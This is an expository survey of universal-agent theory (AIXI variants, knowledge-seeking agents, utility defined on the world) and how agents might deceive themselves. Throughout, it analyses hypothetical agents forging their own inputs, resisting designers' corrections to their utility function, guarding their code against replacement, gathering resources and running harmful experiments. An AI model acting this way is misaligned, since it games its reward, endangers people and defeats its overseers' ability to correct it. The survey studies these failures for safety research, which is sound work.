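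A prediction-seeking agent might accept even more readily. Suppose it now guesses 90 percent of the traffic pictures correctly and is offered permanent darkness. Its utility function scores guesses made from its prior, not those of whatever program is running, so these guesses still count after the change. If the offer is false and the camera keeps showing the same traffic, the guesses will still be right 90 percent of the time. The agent therefore risks nothing by accepting, and will accept if its credence that the offer is true is above zero. An agent that already shows itself black pictures would gain nothing from the offer.

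### When an agent leaves its own goal alone

The Gambit offers utility by the agent's present standard, but an agent might instead change the standard. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess program with a bug in its text interface. One command would set its utility to 1 whatever happened on the board. In their model, each action also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step, and they compare three kinds of agent:

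- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change how it acts.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and foresees how its modified self will act.

Suppose a robot's work is worth 0.6 per step by its current utility function. If the robot replaced that function with a constant 1, it would stop working properly, and its behaviour from the next step on would be worth 0.1 per step by the original function. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant utility of 1 is worth 100 in total.

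| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its utility function | Value it gives to the change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 | 10.5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that act optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It doesn't choose a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise, because doing so would lower the expected utility. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

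They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The "only if" means that harmlessness isn't guaranteed without both conditions, since an agent unaware of the consequences might still happen never to harm itself. The modifiable agents in Ring and Orseau's equation meet both conditions, because they predict what the returned program will do and score the result with the original u.

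*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for this result. The last is that the reward function must not itself endorse self-modification. The review also notes that model-free reinforcement learners, which do not model the future, fail to judge it by their current utility function, and that Q-learning fails to predict how modifications affect later behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the environment rewards the agent for modifying itself. A realistic agent would accept a genuine offer, and would be right to do so by its current utility function.

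An agent may also find it difficult to predict what its successor will do. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. Such an agent can't approve obviously good modifications if its reasoning about its successors is too weak, but reasoning that is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may lead the agent to approve obviously bad ones.

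Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will protect its utility function even when its designers try to correct a mistake in it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that keeps it from its goal. A realistic agent may also remove a rule that forces it to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. An agent that can edit itself might therefore remove the exploration component that Lattimore and Hutter added to guarantee learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar conflict in self-modifying learners, whose edits can improve performance while making later corrections less effective.

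An agent that keeps its utility function unchanged can still forge its inputs. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess program might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program, so that it receives high reward without winning. The theorem doesn't protect the observations that go into the function. Likewise, the parcel robot will not replace its goal with a constant 1, because its successor would then have no reason to obtain the three images, but it will forge those images.

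### Universal agents inside their world

In Ring and Orseau's model, a computer outside the world still runs the agent. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) dropped this assumption and proposed a measure of intelligence for agents computed by the environment, which can modify them and limits them in time and space. In their work on memory, which the environment can also access, they found that only truly random behaviour can be optimal in certain environments.

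More recent work concentrates on how such an agent should reason about itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how universal agents fail when they are part of their world, and Wyeth (2025) continues this line of research in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace AIXI's possible environments with possible "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings. Their agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge to the truth.

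This might let an agent learn how each modification will change its behaviour, which Everitt and colleagues had to assume it already knew. An agent that predicts its own actions could in principle learn that programs like it stop working after certain commands. But Meulemans and colleagues developed the theory mainly for encounters between agents. In their main example, two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates because its choice is evidence of what the other will do. Their agents are still reinforcement learners, so predicting their own actions does not remove their incentive to forge the reward.

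*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes an agent that acts on predictions instead of maximising reward. The agent considers computable explanations of whole histories of actions and observations, and samples each action from what those explanations predict. Unlike the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it does not treat its own actions as evidence. It has no utility to gain from a delusion box, but it might still use one if the explanations it favours predict that it will.

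## The agent that seeks knowledge

The last of Ring and Orseau's four agents tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. They argue that it has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it can't rule out anything about the outside world using observations it wrote itself.

### Utility for ruling out worlds

Ring and Orseau define the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function as

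u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the programs consistent with the history. Each program that the agent discards lowers ρ(h) and so raises its utility. The horizon function w(t, k) is 1 when k − t equals a constant m and 0 otherwise, so the agent cares only about how much it will know m steps from now. (This utility lies between −1 and 0, although the general theory asks for values between 0 and 1. Adding 1 fixes this without changing any of the agent's choices.)

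Suppose eight worlds are equally likely and a robot can look behind one of two doors. Looking behind the first door will rule out four worlds. Looking behind the second will show whether one particular world is the true one. With probability 1/8 it is, and the other seven are ruled out. Otherwise, only that world is ruled out. The original probabilities of the remaining worlds add up to 1/2 after the first door and, on average, to (1/8)² + (7/8)², or about 0.78, after the second. The robot prefers the lower total, so it opens the first door.

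With a one-step horizon, the agent picks the action for which the squared probabilities of the possible observations have the smallest sum. It therefore favours actions whose results it can't foresee, whereas the prediction-seeking agent picks the action whose result it can guess most reliably. Ring and Orseau call the two agents opposites "in many ways". In a deterministic world, each wrong guess discards at least half of the remaining weight, so the knowledge-seeking agent looks for situations in which it would make the mistakes that the prediction-seeking agent tries to avoid. They aren't exact opposites, because a correct guess can also be informative. If a guess with a probability of only 0.51 turns out to be correct, it discards the other 49 percent of the weight.

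Because only a distant step counts, the agent will cross a long, dull corridor to reach a library. But the timing of what it learns doesn't matter to it, as long as it learns it by that step. If one book remains and the horizon is ten steps, reading it now and reading it several steps later have the same value. The horizon moves forward with the agent, so a tie-breaking rule that puts "wait" before "read" would make it wait forever. This can't happen while there is more to learn than the agent can learn within the horizon.

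### Why the box teaches it nothing

Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which knows its environment, "will not consistently use the delusion box". In the example of the camera at the road junction, all the worlds with a working filter together have a weight of 2^(−20), and the true world has a weight of 2^(−1000). If the agent orders black pictures, every world with a working filter predicts black, so none of these worlds drops out and ρ(h) can't fall below 2^(−20). If the agent watches the traffic instead, ρ(h) can fall towards 2^(−1000), so the agent leaves the filter alone.

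Like the informed prediction-seeking agent, this agent has a utility function that contains the original prior. It therefore behaves like a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the demonstrations that would tell a beginner the most. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect similar behaviour from the agent that has to learn. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau supports this expectation by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent's value converges to the best achievable. Leike and Hutter state this result for deterministic computable environments.

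The word "consistently" is needed too, because the argument rules out only a lasting loss of information. A learning agent may have to try the filter to find out whether it has one, and it may test further settings to learn how the filter works. It is also indifferent to settings that lose no information, such as one that turns every picture upside down.

The agent's preference for the junction is also very small in absolute terms. Once ρ(h) has reached 2^(−20), everything the agent could still learn is worth less than one millionth of a unit of utility. This makes no difference to an agent with no other goal. But if the designers added a tiny bonus for saving electricity, the bonus would soon outweigh the value of learning more. A utility of −log₂ ρ(h) would avoid this problem, because each halving of the remaining weight would be worth one bit, however little weight was left.

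Orseau told Muehlhauser that, unlike reward, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows any information it would introduce. He added that he wasn't completely sure, but that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. It probably isn't the only one, since a goal-seeking agent whose observations must spell out a valid proof of a theorem can't fake success either.

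Orseau's reason also assumes that the agent can foresee what its own programs will do. A universal agent has the computing power for this, but a physical robot doesn't. The robot could program its filter to display digits of π that it had never computed. Each digit would surprise it, and the digits would never run out, but it would learn only a little mathematics and nothing about the traffic.

### Addiction to noise

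In the same interview, Orseau acknowledged a more serious problem, which is that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments it may mistake noise for information and stare forever at a television showing static, which Orseau said one could well consider self-delusion.

Suppose the television shows 10,000 dots, each black or white with equal probability. Every new picture divides ρ(h) by 2^10,000. A picture of the junction might divide it by 30, and nothing that happens in the traffic can reduce it as much as the television does.

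By its own standard, the agent isn't making a mistake. If every possible environment is a deterministic program, each program that produces the static must contain its own list of dots, and each picture rules out almost all of the lists. The agent learns which dots appeared, but this doesn't help it predict the next picture or anything else.

Noise also undermines the argument about the delusion box. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument assumes the code in the box can't produce random outputs. Ring and Orseau's box meets this condition because it applies a fixed function to each observation. If the box contained a random generator, the agent could order pictures of random dots, and each one would discard nearly all of the worlds with a working filter. ρ(h) would keep falling below 2^(−20). The agent would blind itself with static just as the prediction-seeking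 agent blinds itself with black pictures, and it would have no reason to stop. A physical filter could easily have a source of randomness, since a camera in the dark produces noise when its gain is turned up.

### Rewarding information instead of surprise

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by changing what it maximises. Their agent, KL-KSA, considers environments that involve chance, and its utility is the amount by which an observation reduces the entropy of its beliefs about which environment is the true one:

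information gain = entropy of beliefs before − entropy of beliefs after.

Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that room 12 is occupied or empty, so its beliefs have an entropy of one bit. It then watches someone toss a fair coin, which lands heads. Heads had a probability of 1/2, so it carries one bit of surprise. But heads was equally probable whether or not the room was occupied, so the robot's beliefs about the room stay at 50–50 and the information gain is zero. If the robot opens the door to room 12 instead, what it sees also carries one bit of surprise, but the information gain is one bit. The 2011 agent values watching the toss and opening the door equally, while KL-KSA opens the door.

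Many experiments mix noise with information. Suppose the robot has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. It expects heads with probability 3/4, so the expected surprise of a flip is 0.81 bits. On average, 0.5 bits would remain even if the robot knew which coin it had, so only the other 0.31 bits are information about the coin.

| Experiment | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise | Information |
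|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin that is fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Open the door to room 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The expected surprise is always the sum of the other two columns. An agent that maximises surprise can toss a fair coin forever and gain a bit each time. KL-KSA will toss the doubtful coin for a while, but it can expect to gain at most one bit in total, because it started with only one bit of uncertainty about the coin.

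This also deals with the random generator in the box. Once the agent knows how the generator works, the probabilities of the random dots are the same in every world it still considers possible, so the dots have no value to it. Orseau's claim that an agent can't fake knowledge therefore holds for KL-KSA even with a random box, as long as the agent can foresee what its own programs will do.

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI generally does not. They also show that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It would have nothing more to learn in a trap where every observation is the same. Orseau also expected the new agent to be less of a "monomaniac", since it seemed likely to sometimes leave one source of information to explore elsewhere.

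Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent that maximises entropy goes wrong for another reason. Two worlds are equally likely, and each may end instead of returning an observation. Action α returns an observation only 10 percent of the time, but that observation reveals which world the agent is in. Action β returns an observation 50 percent of the time, but it is the same in both worlds. If the agent computes entropy from these raw probabilities, α scores 0.43 bits and β scores 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing about which world it is in. Rescaling the observation probabilities to sum to 1 corrects the error, because α then scores one bit and β zero.

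### The gridworld experiments

Aslanides tested these agents in *AIXIjs* (2017), a simulation that runs in a web browser. The standard environment was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, with one dispenser that gave a reward at random 75 percent of the time. Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs of 200 steps each, comparing KL-KSA with two agents that seek improbable observations. The Square agent's utility for an observation is minus its probability, and the Shannon agent's is minus the logarithm of that probability.

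In the "Hooked on noise" experiment, Aslanides placed a noisy tile next to the starting position. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agents expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped there and watched the noise, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

Aslanides built this environment to trap the two agents, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter. A second experiment, without the noisy tile, is more informative about that. The table shows the average percentage of the maze each agent had explored after 200 steps. In one version the agents were uncertain about every tile, and in the other they knew the layout but not where the dispenser was.

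| Agent | Uncertain about every tile | Uncertain only about the dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 | 77.2 |
| Square | 86.9 | 66.2 |
| Shannon | 72.7 | 65.9 |

In the second version, the Square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser once they had found it, because its random rewards were the only noise left in the maze. The dispenser, an ordinary feature of the environment, therefore had the same effect as the trap. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn at that point, so it valued all actions equally and wandered at random, which partly explains its score of 77.2. Standard deviations between runs were 20 to 30 percentage points in this version, so the gap between KL-KSA and the other agents is less certain than in the first version. The Shannon agent's low score in the first version may reflect a difficulty with planning, since its utility has no upper limit.

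The two columns also show how much KL-KSA's exploration depends on the prior. *AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity, up to the choice of prior and possible environments. That qualification is important, because KL-KSA explored either nearly the whole maze or only three quarters of it, depending on what its designer had left uncertain.

Information gain is also difficult to compute outside such small worlds. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of methods that reward agents for exploring, finds that information gain should in theory keep an agent away from noise but is hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks. If a designer uses prediction error instead, the agent may again be drawn to noise.

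### What the agent does for its designers

Ring and Orseau conclude that, of the agents they compare, the knowledge-seeking one may be the best basis for building a general intelligence, because it behaves as designed even when it can deceive itself. But this is a low standard, since it is designed only to gain knowledge. A knowledge-seeking parcel robot would deliver the parcel only if the delivery taught it more than anything else it could do. It would probably open the parcel first, and it would have no reason to tell anyone what was inside. Hibbard describes the agent's utility and horizon functions as very specialised.

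Orseau presents the agent as completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to reward it. Removing the reward signal prevents the agent from forging it, but also prevents a teacher from using it to steer the agent. The designers would have to motivate the agent with information, for example by unlocking a new room after each delivery, but the agent would look for its own way into the room.

### When its code is at risk

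If the environment can rewrite the knowledge-seeking agent's code, the agent has a reason to survive, because it can't keep choosing informative actions once its code has been replaced. Ring and Orseau say this makes it "somewhat more timorous", but they argue that it doesn't reduce to the survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

Their argument uses a simpler agent, which gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent whose code has changed receives only predictable inputs. An agent that is surprised must therefore have intact code, but an agent with intact code may still predict an observation correctly, so a utility function that rewards surprise differs from one that rewards intact code. This doesn't yet show that the agents behave differently, since a knowledge-seeking agent in constant danger might spend most of its time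 guarding its code.

A knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently from a reinforcement-learning agent that forges its reward when protecting itself takes time away from learning. Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent learns one bit per step, values each bit equally, looks 1,000 steps ahead and faces a 0.1 percent risk of replacement at each step. It can expect to learn about 632 bits. If it could end the risk by spending 200 steps building a barricade, without learning anything in that time, it could expect 655 bits, so it would build the barricade. If the barricade took 300 steps, it could expect only 518 bits, so it would accept the risk and keep learning. The reinforcement-learning agent would build either barricade, because it would keep receiving its forged reward while it built.

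The 2011 utility function makes the agent far more cautious than this, because −ρ(h) barely improves after the first few bits. Learning 10 bits for certain gives a utility of about −0.001. A 99 percent chance of learning 1,000 bits, with a 1 percent chance of replacement after the first bit, gives an expected utility of about −0.005. The agent therefore chooses the 10 bits, whereas an agent whose utility was the number of bits learned would take the gamble.

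### Whether curiosity is safe

Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents may still take unintended instrumental actions, which don't raise utility directly but make the agent better able to raise it later. Following an argument by Stephen Omohundro, he lists self-protection, keeping the utility function intact and gaining resources. The objection is strongest for resources, since more cameras, vehicles and laboratories would nearly always let the agent observe more. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of how well AI models reason about themselves, also notes that knowledge-seeking can be a component of power-seeking.

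The agent's experiments could do harm even if it never sought power. Suppose the robot at the junction doesn't know how drivers would respond if every traffic light turned green at once, and considers two answers equally likely. The lights never do this by themselves, so watching the traffic won't settle the question. Switching them all to green is worth one bit of information, and the utility function subtracts nothing for the collisions.

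People are complicated and hard to predict, which gives a curious agent a reason to keep some of them available for study, but not to respect what they want. KL-KSA values only what it can still learn, not unpredictability itself, and people might reveal more under conditions they would never choose.

The agent is also unlikely to run out of questions. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can refute it, and on Wednesday the agent can consider the same hypothesis with a later date. An agent with a universal prior always has hypotheses like this left, although they may carry very little weight.

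Resisting the delusion box makes the knowledge-seeking agent more dangerous in one respect. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents that forge their inputs are useless to their designers, but they often have little reason to disturb anyone else. The knowledge-seeking agent remains interested in the world, and it values people only for what they can teach it.

Curiosity might be easier to control as one component of an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that thorough exploration leads to destruction or incapacity. They propose an agent called Mentee, which has a mentor and explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. In a simple environment where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and earlier agents designed to approach optimal behaviour. Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, maximises reward by default and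 seeks information whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. But its goal is still reward, so its curiosity would only help it find a delusion box that gave more reward than doing its task.

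## Defining utility on the world instead of on the inputs

The knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the world, but it has no particular task there. Designers who want a parcel delivered need an agent that values the delivery itself, not the images that usually accompany it. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) compares an agent whose utility depends on its perceptions to a person who cares about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the people themselves. But no agent can observe the state of the world directly. In 2012, Hibbard proposed that the agent should infer that state from its history and compute its utility from the result.

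### Inference first, utility second

The agent begins by choosing the single model that best explains its history. A model here is a program that can involve chance and has internal states, such as the position of a parcel. The agent picks

q₀ = the model q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For example, suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the first model takes one more bit to describe, its prior is half as large, so the agent chooses the fair coin.

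The agent then considers each sequence of internal states, z, that the model might have passed through, and weights the utility of each by its probability:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

If the parcel robot's utility is 1 when the parcel is in room 12 and 0 otherwise, and its model gives that a probability of 0.98, then u(h) is 0.98.

Now suppose the robot programs its filter to show the number on the door, the open door and the signed receipt. The history contains the program as well as the images. According to the model, the images would appear whether or not the parcel was in room 12, so they are not evidence of a delivery. The forged string was worth 1 to the goal-seeking agent but is worth nothing to this one, only because u(h) takes actions into account and the goal-seeking agent's utility function does not.

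Hibbard's proposal leaves the three equations for a universal agent unchanged, because u(h) is still a function of the history. It is also consistent with Ring and Orseau's results, since those concern utility functions that depend only on observations.

### Three hidden bits

Hibbard illustrates the proposal with a world that consists of three bits, s, r and v. At each step:

- the new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value;
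- the new r is the old s;
- the new v is the old r.

The agent sees s and v but never r. Its action includes a guess and a switch. When the switch is on, the agent sees two values of its own choosing in place of s and v, so the switch acts as a delusion box. The agent's actions don't affect any of the three bits. Its utility is 1 when its guess equals r, and 0 otherwise.

The agent doesn't know these rules at first, so a separate utility function motivates it to learn them during a long training period. With the switch off, the two visible bits usually repeat a cycle of seven configurations. Two bits have only four configurations, so they could not keep their place in such a cycle without a third bit. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been had the switch stayed off. The agent can therefore infer that the world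 has a memory separate from what the agent sees. Hibbard wrote a short program that checked 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values of similar simplicity, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. With the switch off, it always guesses correctly, because the hidden bit is the value of s that it saw one step earlier. Now suppose it turns the switch on and leaves it on. Its first guess is still certain, since it saw s just before. Its second guess depends on a value of s that it never saw and has to calculate, and the calculation is wrong if the rule failed at that step. Later guesses depend on more and more updates that might have failed. If a guess depends on n such updates, it is correct when an even number of them failed, which has probability

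(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2.

Working through the rules gives the following values.

| Guess after turning the switch on | Updates that may have failed (n) | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4th | 2 | 0.980 |
| 5th | 3 | 0.971 |
| 71st | 40 | 0.723 |

In the long run, the agent does no better than a coin flip. It loses 0.01 from even a single blind step, because it misses a value of s that it needs for a later guess. It gains nothing from using the switch, because changing what it sees doesn't change the hidden bit, so it leaves its inputs alone.

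### What the proposal takes for granted

Hibbard says that his demonstration rests on examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He argues more generally that an agent needs accurate estimates of the world to maximise utility, and must keep observing to get them. But observing raises expected utility only if what the agent sees might change what it does next. For example, a robot that is 98 percent sure of its delivery expects, on average, to be 98 percent sure after looking, because a look may reassure it or reveal a mistake. Looking therefore helps only if the robot might act on what it sees. In the three-bit world, every observation is worth making because it helps with a later guess.

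In a deterministic world, observations can lose this value altogether. If the rule for s never failed, an agent that had learned it could calculate the hidden bit forever without looking. Hibbard acknowledges that such an agent would have no reason to keep observing. It would be indifferent to the switch, so the tie-breaking rule would decide whether it went blind. Going blind does no harm if the agent's model is right, but the agent treats its best model as true, and without observations it would never discover an error. Hibbard suggests alternating the permanent utility function with the training one so that the agent keeps learning.

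The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so they can't refer to the model's variables. In the example they write "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for a variable that fits. This description fails if every variable is visible or if two are hidden. Hibbard thinks designers can write descriptions that work in the physical world, where they know roughly what the agent will find, but not in an environment they know nothing about. In another of his examples, an agent that gets utility 1 when John Smith is healthy has to recognise both John Smith and health in its own model. He assumes that a suitable method for matching descriptions to the model exists, but doesn't describe one.

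If the parcel robot's designers describe the parcel with photographs, the robot may match the description to anything in its model that looks like those photographs, including a cardboard copy. The robot would then have a reason to make cardboard copies, although it would have no use for the filter.

A utility function defined on the world can also refer to the wrong part of it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the state of the world includes the state of the delusion box. "The sensor shows a reward of 1" is a fact about the world, and an agent whose utility depended on that fact would rig its sensor. They therefore split the state into the box's setting and everything else. They prove that if the utility function ignores the box's setting, the agent's expected utility depends only on the rest of the state, so the agent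 has no incentive to deceive itself. If changing the setting can alter utility only slightly, the incentive is also slight. They report that Hibbard regards his own utility functions as different in spirit, though they think a similar argument covers both.

### A delivery the robot can never be sure of

Suppose the designers give the parcel robot a goal about the world, so that it gets utility 1 at the step when the parcel first reaches room 12. The robot then gains nothing from forging the delivery, even if it is certain that the box exists.

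Unlike the original goal-seeking agent, an agent with utility defined on the world can never be certain that it has finished, because it has to infer where the parcel is. The number on the door may have been wrong, or someone may have swapped the parcels. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI never assigns zero probability to having fallen short, so it never stops.

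Suppose that after the delivery, the robot estimates a 2 percent chance that it left the parcel in the wrong room. If it did, another look has a 90 percent chance of revealing the mistake, which the robot can then correct. The first look is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 of a successful delivery. If the robot finds nothing wrong, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.2 percent, so a second look is worth about 0.0018 and a third about 0.00018. The value never reaches zero, and standing still is worth nothing, so the robot keeps checking. Its strong preference for speed doesn't prevent this, because it makes a late correction less valuable but not worthless.

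A robot that walks up and down a corridor to check a door is harmless, but a universal agent would work out how to get better instruments, which would make its checks more informative. If its utility were 1 at every step while the parcel was in room 12, it would also have a reason to guard the room.

The designers could subtract utility for each look. If the penalty were 0.001, the robot would look twice and then stop, since a third look would gain it less than that. This works as long as the penalty covers everything the robot might use. If the designers penalize use of its battery but not of the building's security cameras, it will stop walking and watch the cameras forever.

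Designers might instead tell the robot to be satisfied once it is sure enough, for example by giving it utility 1 at every step where its credence in the delivery is at least 0.95. The utility then depends on the robot's belief, which can give it a reason to prefer worse evidence. Suppose its credence is 0.9. A perfect test would confirm the delivery with probability 0.9. A sloppy test that passes every real delivery and 47 percent of failed ones would give a pass with probability about 0.947, and a pass would raise the credence to just over 0.95. The robot therefore prefers the sloppy test. Once its credence reaches 0.95, further evidence can't increase its utility but could reduce it, so the robot has a reason to avoid looking. It could even use the delusion box to block further evidence, by programming its filter to show black pictures.

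Hibbard's own agent might avoid endless checking because it relies on a single model. If that model leaves no doubt about where the parcel is, the robot stops checking. But relying on one model means ignoring the possibility that it is wrong, which the checking was meant to guard against.

### Predicting the world instead of the received input

Hibbard's second example in effect changes the prediction-seeking agent in the same way, although he doesn't present it that way. A visible bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can again replace what it sees. Its utility is 1 when its guess from the previous step equals the real bit. An agent that observes the bit guesses correctly at three steps out of four and half the time at the other, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps replacing its input, it averages 0.5. An agent whose guesses were scored against its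 input would average 1 by replacing that input, so scoring them against the real bit makes observing the better choice.

Hibbard concludes that this agent will not delude itself, but he has shown only that it will not do so all the time. The bit changes at most once in four steps, so the agent needs to see it only once after each possible change. It can use the box for the other three steps without losing utility. His conclusion is better supported in the three-bit world, where the agent loses utility at each step when it doesn't observe the environment.

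How the camera robot at the road junction can make its predictions easier depends on which part of the world the designers ask it to predict. If they score its predictions against the picture that reaches the lens, before the filter alters it, the filter no longer helps. The robot can still drive into the dark cupboard, where the picture reaching the lens is black. If they score its predictions against the traffic at the junction, the cupboard doesn't help either, but the robot can still drag barriers across the road to stop the traffic, which makes it easy to predict.

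| What the guess is scored on | Black pictures from the filter | Hiding in the cupboard | Closing the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture the robot receives | Raises utility | Raises utility | Raises utility |
| The picture that reaches the lens | No use | Raises utility | Raises utility |
| The traffic at the junction | No use | No use | Raises utility |

The last column stays the same because closing the road doesn't falsify anything. The robot correctly predicts a world that it has made simpler. Hibbard's examples exclude this possibility because the agent's actions don't affect the bits. Suppose instead that the agent in his second example could jam the bit in one position by working at it for ten steps, guessing correctly only half the time while it worked. On average, it would lose 3.75 correct guesses during the work and gain one eighth of a correct guess at every later step, so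 jamming the bit would give it more correct guesses in total over any horizon longer than 40 steps. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to give the agent something to predict that it can't influence, such as the weather on another planet.

### Giving AIXI a utility function over programs

Contributors to the LessWrong forum approached the same problem from AIXI's side. Mennen objected in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that Heinisch's utility function on histories still covers only what the agent can see. Everything that happens follows from the program that the world runs on, together with the agent's actions, so Mennen proposed a utility function U(q, actions) of exactly those two things. The agent chooses the actions that maximise

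Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · U(q, actions),

where the sum runs over the programs consistent with its history, and its later actions may depend on what it observes. Unlike Hibbard's agent, it doesn't commit itself to one model, so it takes account of the chance that its best explanation is wrong.

Mennen writes that this formulation carries no danger of wireheading. That is true only if U is well chosen, since a designer could write a U that gives high utility to programs in which the camera displays a receipt. Writing a good U is also extremely hard, because Mennen's designers have to say in advance, for every possible program, whether it contains a parcel in room 12. Hibbard's designers have the easier task of describing a parcel well enough for the agent to find it in one learned model.

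In principle, any such U can be converted into a utility function on histories by taking its weighted average over the programs that fit the history. Suppose two programs fit the robot's history, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16, and the parcel is in room 12 only in the first. The history then has a utility of (1/8)/(3/16), or 2/3. A utility function on histories can therefore express everything that Mennen's can. Defining utility on the world spares the designers from working out this average, which they could never do because it involves every program consistent with the history.

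The average is only as good as the programs in it. If the real world is too complicated for any program the agent considers, all the surviving programs are approximations. They survived because they predict the agent's observations well, but they may still be wrong about things the agent can't see. A program might predict every picture from the robot's camera and be wrong about what is inside the parcel.

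Wyeth and Hutter have since given such ideas a firmer mathematical basis. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, a class that they say includes the earlier proposals by Mennen and Hibbard. They had to deal with programs that output a few observations and then nothing more. No general procedure can identify all such programs, so the agent can't exclude them, and the utility function must assign a value to histories that end early.

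One option is to treat the break in the history as the agent's death. Suppose action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything. If the weight of rewards halves at each step, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. This calculation gives no value to anything after the end. That suits an agent that seeks reward, but not one with a goal in the world, since a parcel stays delivered after the robot has been crushed. Under the death interpretation, the designers can give the broken-off history whatever utility they think right, so they could include the value of the delivery.

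The other option is to treat the break as the agent's ignorance of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter then compute expected utility with a Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, and recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. They know of no strong argument that the missing predictions correspond to a chance of death, and they find the ignorance option slightly easier to compute. Their theory covers how to maximise a given utility function but not which one to choose, so it applies equally to an agent that would forge its inputs.

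### Learning what to value

If the designers can't write the utility function, they might have the agent learn it. LessWrong's *value learning* entry traces this suggestion to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey argued that an agent rewarded in the usual way would maximise the reward at the expense of what people valued. He proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions U and weights each one by its probability given the history:

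value of a future history h = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own world, explains why defining utility on the world might help, using the example of a black box that issues rewards according to what people would want. An agent that tries to get high output from the box has a reason to break into it. An agent that runs the predicted outcomes of its plans through the box doesn't, because the current box would give a low score to any plan to break into it. The same principle leads the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues to keep its own utility function.

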